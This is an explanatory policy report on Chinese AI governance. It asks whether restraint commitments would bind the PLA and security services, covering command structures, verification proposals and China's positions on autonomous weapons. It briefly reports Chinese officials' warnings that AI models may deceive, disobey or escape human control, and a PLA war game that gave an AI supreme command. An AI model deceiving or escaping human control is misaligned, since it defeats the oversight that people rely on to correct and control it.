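# Whether Chinese AI restraint commitments would bind the People's Liberation Army and security services

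## The army, the security services and the civilian regulators in China

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through civilian agencies, chiefly its internet regulator. They do not command China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), or run the country's intelligence service. A Chinese promise to limit AI could therefore change what Chinese companies do without changing military and intelligence programmes. This became a practical question in May 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met and their governments announced official talks on AI. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, published soon afterwards, identifies a different Chinese counterpart for American officials on nearly every subject.

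### A Party army

The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party. Article 21 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020; official English text from China Daily) puts the armed forces under Party leadership. The Party exercises that leadership through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi chairs. There are formally two CMCs, one selected by the Party's Central Committee and the other by the National People's Congress, China's legislature, according to the military chapter of Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. The same people normally sit on both, so the distinction rarely matters in practice. Its main effect is to give the commission a place in the constitution.

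The Central Military Commission (CMC) sits alongside the State Council, China's civilian cabinet, and each answers separately to the legislature. Article 85 of the constitution makes the State Council the highest organ of state administration, and Article 93 gives direction of the armed forces to the CMC (NPC Observer's translation, *PRC Constitution (2018)*, 2023). The premier, who heads the State Council, has no place in the army's chain of command. China also has a Ministry of National Defence, but unlike the Pentagon, it does not command the forces, which are under the unified command of the CMC.

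Some authority over defence has shifted from the State Council to the CMC. JURIST's *China amended national defense law takes effect* (2021) reported that the 2020 revision gave the commission overall responsibility for defence, which it had previously shared with the State Council. According to the China Daily text of the law, however, the State Council still leads defence research and production under Article 14, and Article 17 requires the two bodies to set up a mechanism for settling major defence questions between them.

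### Three lines of authority

Almost every body discussed here answers to one superior in the state and another in the Party, and the Party superior usually has more authority.

| Body | Place in the state | Party body above it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | National internet and data regulator | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | State Council | Central Science and Technology Commission |
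| PLA and People's Armed Police | State CMC | Party CMC |
| Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | State Council | Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission; Central National Security Commission |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | State Council | The same two commissions |

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* reported on 4 November 2026 that China still had no national law dedicated to AI, though officials promised faster work on one. China instead has narrower rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI content, which the law firm HSF Kramer tracks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote most of the binding rules and enforces them. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), an economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across ministries under an unpublished mandate. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology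 does much of the technical work behind the rules, and the science ministry advises the leadership on where the technology is going.

A civilian regulator in China can also be part of the Party. The CAC doubles as the office of a Party commission that Xi once chaired and that Cai Qi, his chief of staff, now chairs. Sheehan regards this as a fairly direct line to real power, but that power is over online content and the companies that produce it. Being very close to Xi does not necessarily give an official any say over what the air force buys.

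Until 2016, four "general departments", all led by army officers, ran much of the PLA, and the Central Military Commission (CMC) supervised them with a staff of about 1,000. Xi abolished the four departments and moved many of their functions into the CMC itself, which now has 15 departments, commissions and offices (Saunders, Ding and colleagues, *Central Military Commission Reforms*, 2019). These include the bodies that handle weapons development and military technology, including AI. The services, five joint theatre commands and the military's own academies, such as the Academy of Military Sciences, are below the CMC. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force with internal security duties, is also under the CMC and the Party's Central Committee, according to Article 2 of its governing law (China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on the People's Armed Police*, 2020).

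The "chairman responsibility system" concentrates authority further by leaving important military decisions to the CMC's chairman personally. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Updated National Defense Law* traces the idea to the 1982 constitution and recounts how the Party revived it in 2014. It is now Article 16 of the defence law. The CMC has also shrunk, from 11 members before the reforms to seven after them. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of the commission's generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, which left one general beside Xi, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*. That general, Zhang Shengmin, was still the only one in late October, when the Party promoted him to its Politburo, as ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported.

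The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) manages most of China's police, and the Ministry of State Security (MSS) does foreign intelligence, counter-intelligence and a good deal of hacking. Both are departments of the State Council, whose constitutional duties include public security, but they take political direction from the Party. The security chapter of Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* (2024) describes two Party bodies over them: the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which coordinates police, courts and security services, and the Central National Security Commission, which Xi has chaired since its first meeting in 2014. According to China Leadership Monitor, the Party has run this sector through a special committee of some kind since 1949, and close to 2.7 million people now work in it.

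The MSS has also become easier to direct from the top. Local Party committees used to choose the heads of its provincial and city bureaus and pay most of their costs, and many ignored the ministry's wishes. Schwarck (2024), in *The Power Vertical*, uses scattered official references to piece together a reform of about 2016–2017 that gave the ministry control of its bureaus' staff, budgets and oversight. He admits that direct evidence is thin. If he is right, an instruction about AI that reached the minister would be much more likely to reach a hacking team in a provincial bureau than it would have been in 1999.

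Both ministries also help regulate civilian AI. The MPS handles the law-enforcement side, and the MSS helps test for cyber vulnerabilities. So the security services are part of the regulatory system and also among the users that a foreign government would most like that system to restrain.

The military and security chains of command overlap near the top. Asia Society believed in 2024 that the National Security Commission included most of the Central Military Commission (CMC), and the head of the CMC's legal commission sits on the Party's political-legal commission. Xi chairs the bodies that lead both chains. Lower down, they are separate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, a guide to the new talks, describes the military as working through a parallel channel, with its own teams that monitor commercial AI and pass on what the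 army might use.

### Where the arms makers sit

China's defence conglomerates are large state-owned companies, not army units, that make weapons and military electronics. They have ties to both the civilian and military chains of command. Three of the biggest in AI work are China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation and the land-weapons maker NORINCO. The State Council leads defence production. According to Asia Society, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees industry and state-owned assets through the industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies.

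The conglomerates have a civilian owner, but their main customer is the army. Under Article 15 of the defence law, the CMC determines the forces' weapons systems and directs research and production with the State Council. A State Council order to limit AI work could in principle reach the conglomerates' laboratories, but it is unclear whether anyone would issue one against the CMC's wishes. Article 38 also requires anyone who takes a military contract to keep defence secrets, so a civilian inspector who asked what a particular model was for might not get an answer.

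### Military-civil fusion

Private companies and universities become involved through military-civil fusion, the policy of using civilian firms, research and technology to modernise the military, and of moving military technology into civilian use. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, trace it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration". Deng encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, to help the economy and make a wasteful sector more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, and Xi made fusion a pillar of defence policy.

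Deng wanted the arms industry to help the civilian economy, whereas Xi wants the two sectors integrated closely enough for the PLA to draw on the technology and resources of both. That means more technology transfer and opening military procurement to civilian bidders so that the old conglomerates face some competition. McFaul and colleagues rate the success of the procurement reforms as mixed.

Chinese officials have used the phrase less often in public in recent years. Outsiders do not seem to know why. McFaul and colleagues say so too, but they see no change in the underlying goals. The legal basis also remains. The official English version of Article 34 of the defence law keeps Deng's older wording, and Article 35 commits the state to using the resources of the whole society for defence technology.

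Military-civil fusion gives Chinese technology companies reasons and channels to sell to the PLA. It does not put them under the CMC's command, although foreign readers sometimes take it to mean that every Chinese technology company works for the army. McFaul and colleagues found many newer suppliers in military contracts but could not establish that the policy explains their presence. Where the army gets its AI from civilian laboratories, a rule restraining those laboratories also limits what the army can buy. But a company could also use its channels to the PLA to move work that a civilian rule forbids into a military contract that the rule does not cover.

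### What a restraint commitment has to reach

A restraint commitment is a state's promise to limit the development or use of AI. It can range from a spoken pledge between two leaders to a ratified treaty. Commitments vary widely in who must comply with them, and these differences closely match the lines of authority.

A cap on training compute, the computing resources used to train AI, would forbid any training run above a set limit, often measured in arithmetic operations. It would have to cover everyone with enough chips to exceed that limit: private laboratories, cloud companies, state computing centres, conglomerates and any large machines the army runs for itself. Most of these are civilian, and the NDRC already has a large role in civilian computing infrastructure. But a military exemption would weaken the cap, because a single big cluster is enough to train the model that the cap was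 meant to prevent.

A ban on a particular use of AI can apply to far fewer institutions. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing after the May 2026 summit, called this the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries. The promise needs to bind the CMC and the forces that handle nuclear weapons, while the CAC and private laboratories have no part in keeping it. Other bans would have to bind both the military and the security services. A promise not to use AI in attacks on power grids, for instance, would have to cover the PLA's cyber units and the MSS, which according to Asia Society commands several hacker groups that the United States has indicted.

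A duty to test before release falls on developers, and China already has a domestic version. The CAC requires companies to register models and put them through tests before deployment. For most of the past five years it tested mainly for politically unwelcome content, though Sheehan sees it widening its attention to cyberattacks and other dangers. A duty tied to release would clearly cover a company that puts a chatbot online, but it might not cover a military institute that hands a targeting model to a missile brigade, because that is arguably not a release. Negotiators could define release to include such handovers, but then somebody with access to military secrets would have to do the testing. China has no specialist body for judging the risks of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) that has authority across the civilian, security and military systems.

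### What it takes to bind

A commitment binds an organisation if it changes what the organisation does. This is a stricter standard than whether the organisation keeps its promise. An army that never intended to let software launch its missiles can promise not to, and keep that promise for decades, without the promise having any effect. A commitment must pass three tests to bind in this stricter sense.

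A rule can bind the army or the security services only if it covers them, which depends partly on its legal form. Under Article 90 of the constitution, ministries issue rules within their own departments' jurisdiction, so the industry ministry cannot regulate military units. The Central Military Commission (CMC) writes the army's regulations itself. The legislature, however, stands formally above both the State Council and the CMC, and Article 23 of the defence law obliges the armed forces to observe the law. A national AI law could therefore cover the PLA if its drafters wanted it to. A treaty could also cover the PLA, although the State Council, which concludes treaties, would be making promises about an army it does not command.

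Somebody whom the organisation obeys must then order it to comply. For the PLA that means the CMC, and for the MSS it means the minister and the Party bodies above him. Diplomats cannot supply the order. The foreign and commerce ministries can sit at the table, Asia Society observes, but they lack the domestic authority to bring the military and security systems into line. When the two countries held their first AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, China's delegation came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the NDRC, the CAC and the Party's foreign-affairs commission. The list that Sheehan gives includes nobody from the PLA, the MSS or the MPS. (The American list, as far as he knows, had nobody from the Pentagon.)

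Finally, a breach must carry a penalty, which requires someone to detect it. The observer may be Chinese, such as the PLA's discipline inspection system, which reports to Xi without going through the commanders it watches, according to interviews that Saunders and colleagues cite. It may also be a foreign government with satellites and intercepts. The penalty could be the loss of an officer's career, new sanctions, or the other side dropping its half of the bargain. If foreigners cannot detect a breach, only the domestic penalties remain, and those depend on whether China's leaders still want the promise kept.

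## Four views on whether a commitment would bind

On 20 November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Analysts disagree about whether such a promise would change anything inside the PLA. Some expect it to have no effect, some think Xi's word would be enough, some would rely on inspection, and some would rely on promises between the two armies. Most of them treat China as a single party to an agreement and do not discuss the split between its civilian regulators and its army, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to the PLA.

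### Talk, but sign nothing

The week before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advised him to discuss AI with Xi but sign nothing. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* describes two ways in which agreements on technology have failed. One is that a party leaves openly, as Japan did in 1934 when it withdrew from the naval treaty system that had limited battleships since 1922. The remaining members had spent years planning their fleets around those limits. The other is that a party stays in and cheats, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest such programmes in history. R Street thinks the Soviet breach was worse because the countries that kept the treaty did not anticipate it.

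R Street argues that an AI agreement would be prone to both kinds of failure. Inspectors could measure a battleship's tonnage, but the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable values set during training) is a poor guide to what the model can do. R Street also thinks that a research programme that broke a treaty would look just like one that kept it, so an agreement would hold back only the side that honoured it.

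The argument is stronger than R Street makes it, because of how the Chinese state is organised. China's diplomats do not command the army and may not know what it builds, so China could break a promise without its negotiators having lied.

*Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, is similarly distrustful, but starts from nearly the opposite premise. According to the report, the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector" and tolerates no independent centres of power. A Chinese laboratory that promised restraint could not then refuse a request from the army, and foreigners could not treat any Chinese model as purely civilian. But if the Party has erased those boundaries, its order to stop should be as effective as its order to build. The CNAS description therefore gives good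 reason to doubt promises by Chinese companies, but less reason to doubt a promise by Xi.

Bessent made the political version of the case on 8 September 2026, when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

Two other CNAS researchers, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, had already answered the sceptics in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They concede that China did a poor job of keeping earlier promises, including a 2015 deal on hacking. They still call military AI the "most tractable" subject for talks, because both governments want to avoid an accidental war and the United States already has a published policy on military AI to negotiate from. Their argument works best for modest promises, because the United States loses little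 when China cheats on a commitment that only restates what American forces already do. It is much weaker for a cap on training, where the side that complied would give up a great deal.

The sceptics do not object to dialogue. R Street wants crisis channels and approves of the Cold War hotline. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue gives Washington "visibility" into Chinese AI, including its failures and weak points.

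### If Xi wants it

On a more hopeful view, Xi could order the army to keep a promise about AI if he wanted to, because he heads both chains of command. He would not need a ministry or a new law to do it.

Saunders (2026), in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, offers some support. Many scholars have assumed a tacit bargain in which the Party gives the army considerable freedom in military matters in return for political loyalty. Xi has long claimed the right to make every military decision, but in practice he respected many of the army's institutional interests. Saunders thinks that Xi's removal of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in January 2026 was a decisive intervention and that the bargain may no longer hold. Wuthnow, in *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?*, is more cautious. He argues that Xi has largely preserved the army's autonomy, partly to consolidate power and partly to win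 the army's acceptance of his reforms.

Xi would also need a motive, which in this argument is the Party's attachment to control. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, told CNBC in December 2024 that China's leaders would avoid building artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) even if the United States did not exist, "because they want to be in control". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, similarly argues that an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten Party rule. Restraint would then be a way for the Party to protect its own rule.

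In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing had given an AI program supreme command of all branches of the military in computer war games. The program had that authority only in the laboratory. In the real army, the principle that "the Party commands the gun" reserves it to the CMC. A promise to keep humans in command would therefore require the PLA to follow a rule it already has its own reasons to follow.

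Chinese officials and scientists have also spoken of AI escaping human control, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". The committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI standards warned in September that AI might develop beyond human control, and listed deception and disobedience among the risks of the models themselves. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who helps lead China's AI safety institute, said in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng Yi, another of its leaders, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction.

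The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence and chose the statements to show that China might agree to one. Of these speakers, only Xi can give the army orders, and his meaning is uncertain. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, says the Shanghai speech is his first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI. She adds that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and finds it unclear whether China's leaders share Western safety researchers' fears. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a real shift in emphasis since Chinese models approached the frontier, but leaves open whether it is opportunistic.

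Even if the Party fears uncontrolled AI, it might still not restrain the PLA. The Center for American Progress suspects that the Party worries mostly about a reckless American laboratory and believes it can control its own. A leader who believed this would want limits on American companies but might see no reason to slow his own army.

Even if Xi did hold the army back, the promise might not be the reason. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) interpret the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons this way in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They say Biden and Xi each favoured human control for their own reasons, and their officials negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. They consider this a good model for future understandings. However, such a promise would not bind anyone in the strict sense of the word.

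### Designing for distrust

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, once gave the sceptics' reason for not slowing down when he told the World Economic Forum that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with a geopolitical rival (quoted in the blogger tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*). By September 2026 he was calling for "pacing the frontier", ultimately together with China. Writers on verification, the methods for checking that another party keeps an agreement, are trying to make such pacing workable.

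Wagman (2026), who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that fights money laundering, calls for a pact "designed for a world without trust" in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. The pact would define warning signs in advance, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or an unusual jump in computing use. When the signs appeared, both countries would slow or stop specified kinds of development. She accepts that nobody can verify compliance perfectly. Cheating only needs to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each government finds it sensible to comply.

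The most thorough technical case comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They deliberately choose difficult assumptions. Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes that a treaty may have to govern, and a state could spread the training of a large model across many small data centres. If a verification scheme works under these conditions, it matters much less whether a ministry, a company or the PLA runs the machines.

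They answer R Street's point about parameters by proposing to monitor hardware. AI needs specialised chips, which are physical and so easier for governments to count and monitor than data or algorithms. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computation in data centres are unverifiable today but would become verifiable with about five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" now and "limited" after the same effort. An inspector would have to learn in detail how a drone or missile behaves, and armies want to keep that information secret.

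In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also aim for methods that would work against a state determined to conceal a breach. They concentrate on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors would have to check declared data centres and establish that nobody was running hidden ones, such as a secret military cluster. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every difficulty they identified, but they expect states to be able to evade the technical methods until research has advanced a good deal.

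Armies that refuse inspection usually do so to protect secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks the United States and China could check each other without revealing theirs, because a computer can test private data and report only whether the data meet a rule. He would not trust current commercial systems to withstand an attack by either country, and proposes a jointly supervised data centre for the most sensitive work.

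*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty based on this approach, in which the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of training. Such a treaty would depend less on trusting Chinese promises, but it would still require both governments to admit inspectors or monitoring equipment, and the CMC would have to consent for military sites. Wagman avoids part of this difficulty by leaving out military use, since she does not expect the two governments to agree on it soon.

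### Only if both armies promise

The last view is that no one should expect civilian AI rules to restrain any great power's army. Both sides have this problem, and the remedy would be for their militaries to make commitments to each other.

In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, Qi (2026) of Peking University argues for reciprocity, though he does not discuss civilian AI law. He sees AI as central to both countries' military plans and expects neither to make unilateral concessions. When one deploys something new, the other feels pressure to match it, and they may "win the race but lose security". He recommends regular military channels, codes of conduct and a narrow-purpose hotline. During an incident, officials would use the hotline to establish whether a dangerous malfunction was real, faked or spreading, and leave blame until later.

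American and Chinese security experts in an unofficial dialogue have made a similar appeal. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their warning that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave one government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

Qi's examples only partly support the claim of symmetry. As evidence of American restraint, he cites a Pentagon directive that requires human judgement over the use of force and senior review of certain autonomous weapons. That supports the idea that armies follow military rather than civilian rules. For China, he cites position papers and diplomatic initiatives but no equivalent order within the PLA.

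Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an article in which Jin Liang of *Beijing Daily* gives the reasoning more bluntly. The article discusses a 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Eighty-five countries attended and 35 signed a declaration on responsible use, but China and the United States did not. Jin attributes much of the American refusal to a wish to keep its lead, and writes that China is catching up quickly and needs room to develop its own systems. He also gives two reasons that apply to both countries: military AI is so secret that outsiders could hardly verify or enforce a rule, and each state fears that the other will take advantage of its restraint. Jin calls this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by cheating although both would gain from cooperation.

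Other Chinese scholars set conditions for both civilian and military talks. Concordia AI, an AI-safety group, collected several of their statements in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in May 2026. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange safety information on equal terms and said China would not accept review frameworks defined by the United States alone. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and proposed agreeing on red lines. China's state broadcaster took a harder position before the September talks, wanting the United States to prove first that any rules would bind American companies too.

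### Where the views fit together

These positions overlap a good deal. R Street and Qi would both set up a crisis channel, and neither's case for one depends on trusting the other government. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, puts the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September in the same category. Both are voluntary measures to reduce the risk of accidents. They have no verification or enforcement and do not restrain either country's AI.

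Xi's authority and foreign inspection also complement each other, because Xi could order military sites opened to inspectors, and inspection could show outsiders whether the army obeyed. The case for reciprocity also depends on inspection, because Jin's prisoner's dilemma persists as long as neither side can see what the other is doing. However, inspection methods look most promising for data centres, while the commitments Qi and Jin discuss mostly concern weapons and their use.

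The views actually conflict on two narrower points. R Street thinks outsiders could not tell a compliant programme from a cheating one, while Harack and colleagues think they could in a few years, at least for large-scale computing. Those who argue from Xi's self-interest think China might hold back without a bargain, but Qi expects it to make no concession unless the other side makes one too.

### Five questions of fact

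Much of the disagreement comes down to matters on which there is at least some evidence.

1. How far do Chinese law and orders reach? A civilian AI law may exempt the army or be silent about it. Xi could still issue an order through the CMC, but his self-interest would help only if the army and the security services obeyed.

2. Can the military programmes do without civilian laboratories? Limits on companies may do little to slow the PLA if it has enough chips and engineers of its own.

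3. Has China kept its earlier promises? R Street's examples of cheating are Soviet, South African and Iraqi. China's own conduct under weapons treaties and the 2015 hacking deal is better evidence about China.

4. Do Western states exempt their armies in the same way? If they do, the Chinese exemption is ordinary practice and says little about bad faith, and the case for mutual military promises becomes stronger. If Western armies accept limits that the PLA does not, an agreement could hold back one side more than the other.

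5. Could outsiders detect a breach? The answer probably differs between a large training run, a model that an intelligence service uses for hacking, and the software in a missile. A treaty might be enforceable for the first and amount to little more than a statement of intent for the others.

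## What China has said and promised about military AI

China has published statements on military AI since 2016. Most are papers its diplomats submitted to UN meetings, and the rest are speeches, a government white paper and a few sentences in official accounts of summits. None is a treaty, and none provides for inspections or penalties.

| Date | Who spoke for China | Form | Conduct it would rule out |
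|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Delegation to UN weapons talks | Statement at the talks | Using fully autonomous lethal weapons |
| December 2021 | Disarmament ambassador | Position paper | Weapons outside human control; seeking "absolute military advantage" |
| August 2022 | Delegation to the same talks | Working paper | Autonomous weapons that meet all of five conditions |
| November 2024 | Xi | A sentence in each side's account of a summit | Leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine |
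| November 2025 | State Council's information office | White paper | An AI arms race |
| July 2026 | Xi | Speech | AI outside human control |
| September 2026 | State Council | Parallel summit statements | Nothing; it sets up talks and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Xi, according to Bessent | Spoken agreement | Major military operations with no human involved |

Xi, who commands the army, has personally endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. But neither the Central Military Commission (CMC) nor the defence ministry issued any of these documents. The published texts do not show whether officers joined the delegations or approved the drafts.

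### Autonomous weapons, 2016–2018

China's earliest statements concern lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one that bans blinding lasers. In December 2016 China supported a similar binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons.

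China's position was less clear by April 2018. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares China's two papers and finds that China dropped its support for a protocol in the second and defined the weapons very narrowly. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation nevertheless announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), which lobbies for such a treaty, asked what this meant, the delegation stressed that it supported banning only the use of fully autonomous weapons. An army could still design, test and stockpile them. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

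China had still gone further in public than the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain, which all rejected a ban. Kania wonders whether China wanted to pressure democracies, where public opinion about "killer robots" matters more. She points out that the PLA treats international law partly as a weapon for limiting an opponent's freedom of action. She also found that a 2011 PLA dictionary defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, which would include many weapons that the diplomats' definition leaves out.

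Even so, Kania doubts the PLA would release fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield, because its commanders value central control so highly. If she is right, China offered to give up something the PLA did not want.

### The 2021 position paper

China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted the country's first position paper on military AI to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in December 2021, according to *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao, 2021). The full text is in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021).

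Almost every sentence about conduct in the paper has "countries" as its subject. The paper says countries should not seek absolute military advantage through AI or use it to start wars, and should avoid the "premature use" of technologies that could have serious consequences. It says weapons must be under human control, but calls only for "efforts" to make it possible to suspend them at any moment. China wrote the paper as a proposal for all countries, including itself, and did not announce that its own army had adopted any of it.

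The paper also states that countries should "enhance self-restraint" in AI research and development, which matters more for advanced AI than the rules on weapons do. China did not explain what a military would have to stop doing to comply, and the paper assumes that countries will keep developing advanced weapons. The director of a PLA laboratory could therefore agree with all of it without changing the laboratory's work.

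### The 2022 definition applied to a drone swarm

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is more specific. It proposes dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which a treaty would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which governments would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics, nearly identical to those in the 2018 paper.

Suppose an army launches 50 small drones, each with an explosive charge. An operator assigns them an area and orders them to destroy armoured vehicles. The drones find the vehicles, divide the targets among themselves and attack without further human approval, but the operator can call them back by radio.

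| Condition | The swarm | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality: a sufficient lethal charge and the means to use it | Every drone carries explosives | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control at any stage of the task | Nobody approves the attacks, but an operator watches and can intervene | Arguable |
| No way to terminate the operation once it starts | The operator can recall the drones | No |
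| Indiscriminate killing, whatever the conditions, scenario or target | The drones look for armoured vehicles | No |
| Evolution: the weapon teaches itself abilities beyond human expectations | The software does not change in flight | No |

China proposed banning only weapons that have all five characteristics. The swarm lacks at least three, so the ban would not cover it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, a disarmament group's record of the talks, also interprets the five characteristics as "a package".

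The swarm would fall outside the ban even without a recall button, because it would still attack only certain targets and would not learn during its mission. To qualify, a weapon would have to kill indiscriminately, be impossible to stop and develop abilities that its makers had not foreseen. It is hard to imagine any army buying such a weapon, so a ban on these terms would cover almost nothing that the PLA, or anyone else, is likely to build. China also wrote that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" these five. If negotiators added a sixth and still required a weapon to meet them all, the ban would be even narrower.

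The swarm without a recall button would not be an acceptable weapon either, because China defines acceptable weapons as ones that are always under human control and that people can suspend at any time. The original swarm could also stop meeting that definition if an enemy jammed its radio. The paper has no rule for weapons that fall between the two categories. Even for acceptable weapons, it leaves each country to decide on its own measures.

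Chinese delegates to the talks did not consider the definition narrow, according to an interview study quoted in a forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*. They expected advanced countries such as the United States to be able to build weapons with no human oversight before long. The interviewers thought the definition set an extremely high threshold. The delegates may well be right about the technology, but such weapons would still escape the ban if their makers trained them to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

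### Summits, a UN vote and the nuclear statement, 2023–2024

A separate series of summits on military AI began in The Hague in February 2023. China and the United States both endorsed the first summit's "call to action", a non-binding text supporting responsible use. China did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action" at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. In November 2023, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so a vote in favour would not have restricted the PLA.

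Also in November 2023, President Biden's officials hoped that Xi would agree to keep autonomous systems out of nuclear command. They got only an understanding that the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, would keep talking to China's senior diplomat, Wang Yi. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests several reasons Xi did not agree. The two countries had hardly discussed military AI before. The United States had already made the same commitment on its own in 2022, so it had nothing new to offer in exchange, and Chinese officials may have distrusted the idea simply because Americans proposed it. Other countries were probably hesitant too, since American diplomats removed a similar nuclear clause from a US declaration on military AI that same month so that other states would endorse it.

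A year later, in Lima, Xi agreed, and Sullivan told reporters that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). Instead of a joint document, each government published its own account, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two together. Both refer to "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", though the leaders "affirmed" the need for it in the American version and "stressed" it in the Chinese one.

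The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) adds that the leaders stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account omits this sentence, which is the only one of the two about how armies develop AI. The omission is odd, because the phrase matches China's own 2021 paper almost word for word. Perhaps Chinese officials were happy to recommend prudence to the world but did not want to promise it to the United States in particular.

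The sentence that both sides published is narrow. The PLA could let software interpret radar warnings, select targets and recommend a launch without contradicting it, provided that a human decided whether to launch. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes the sentence as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, which is broader than either side's text.

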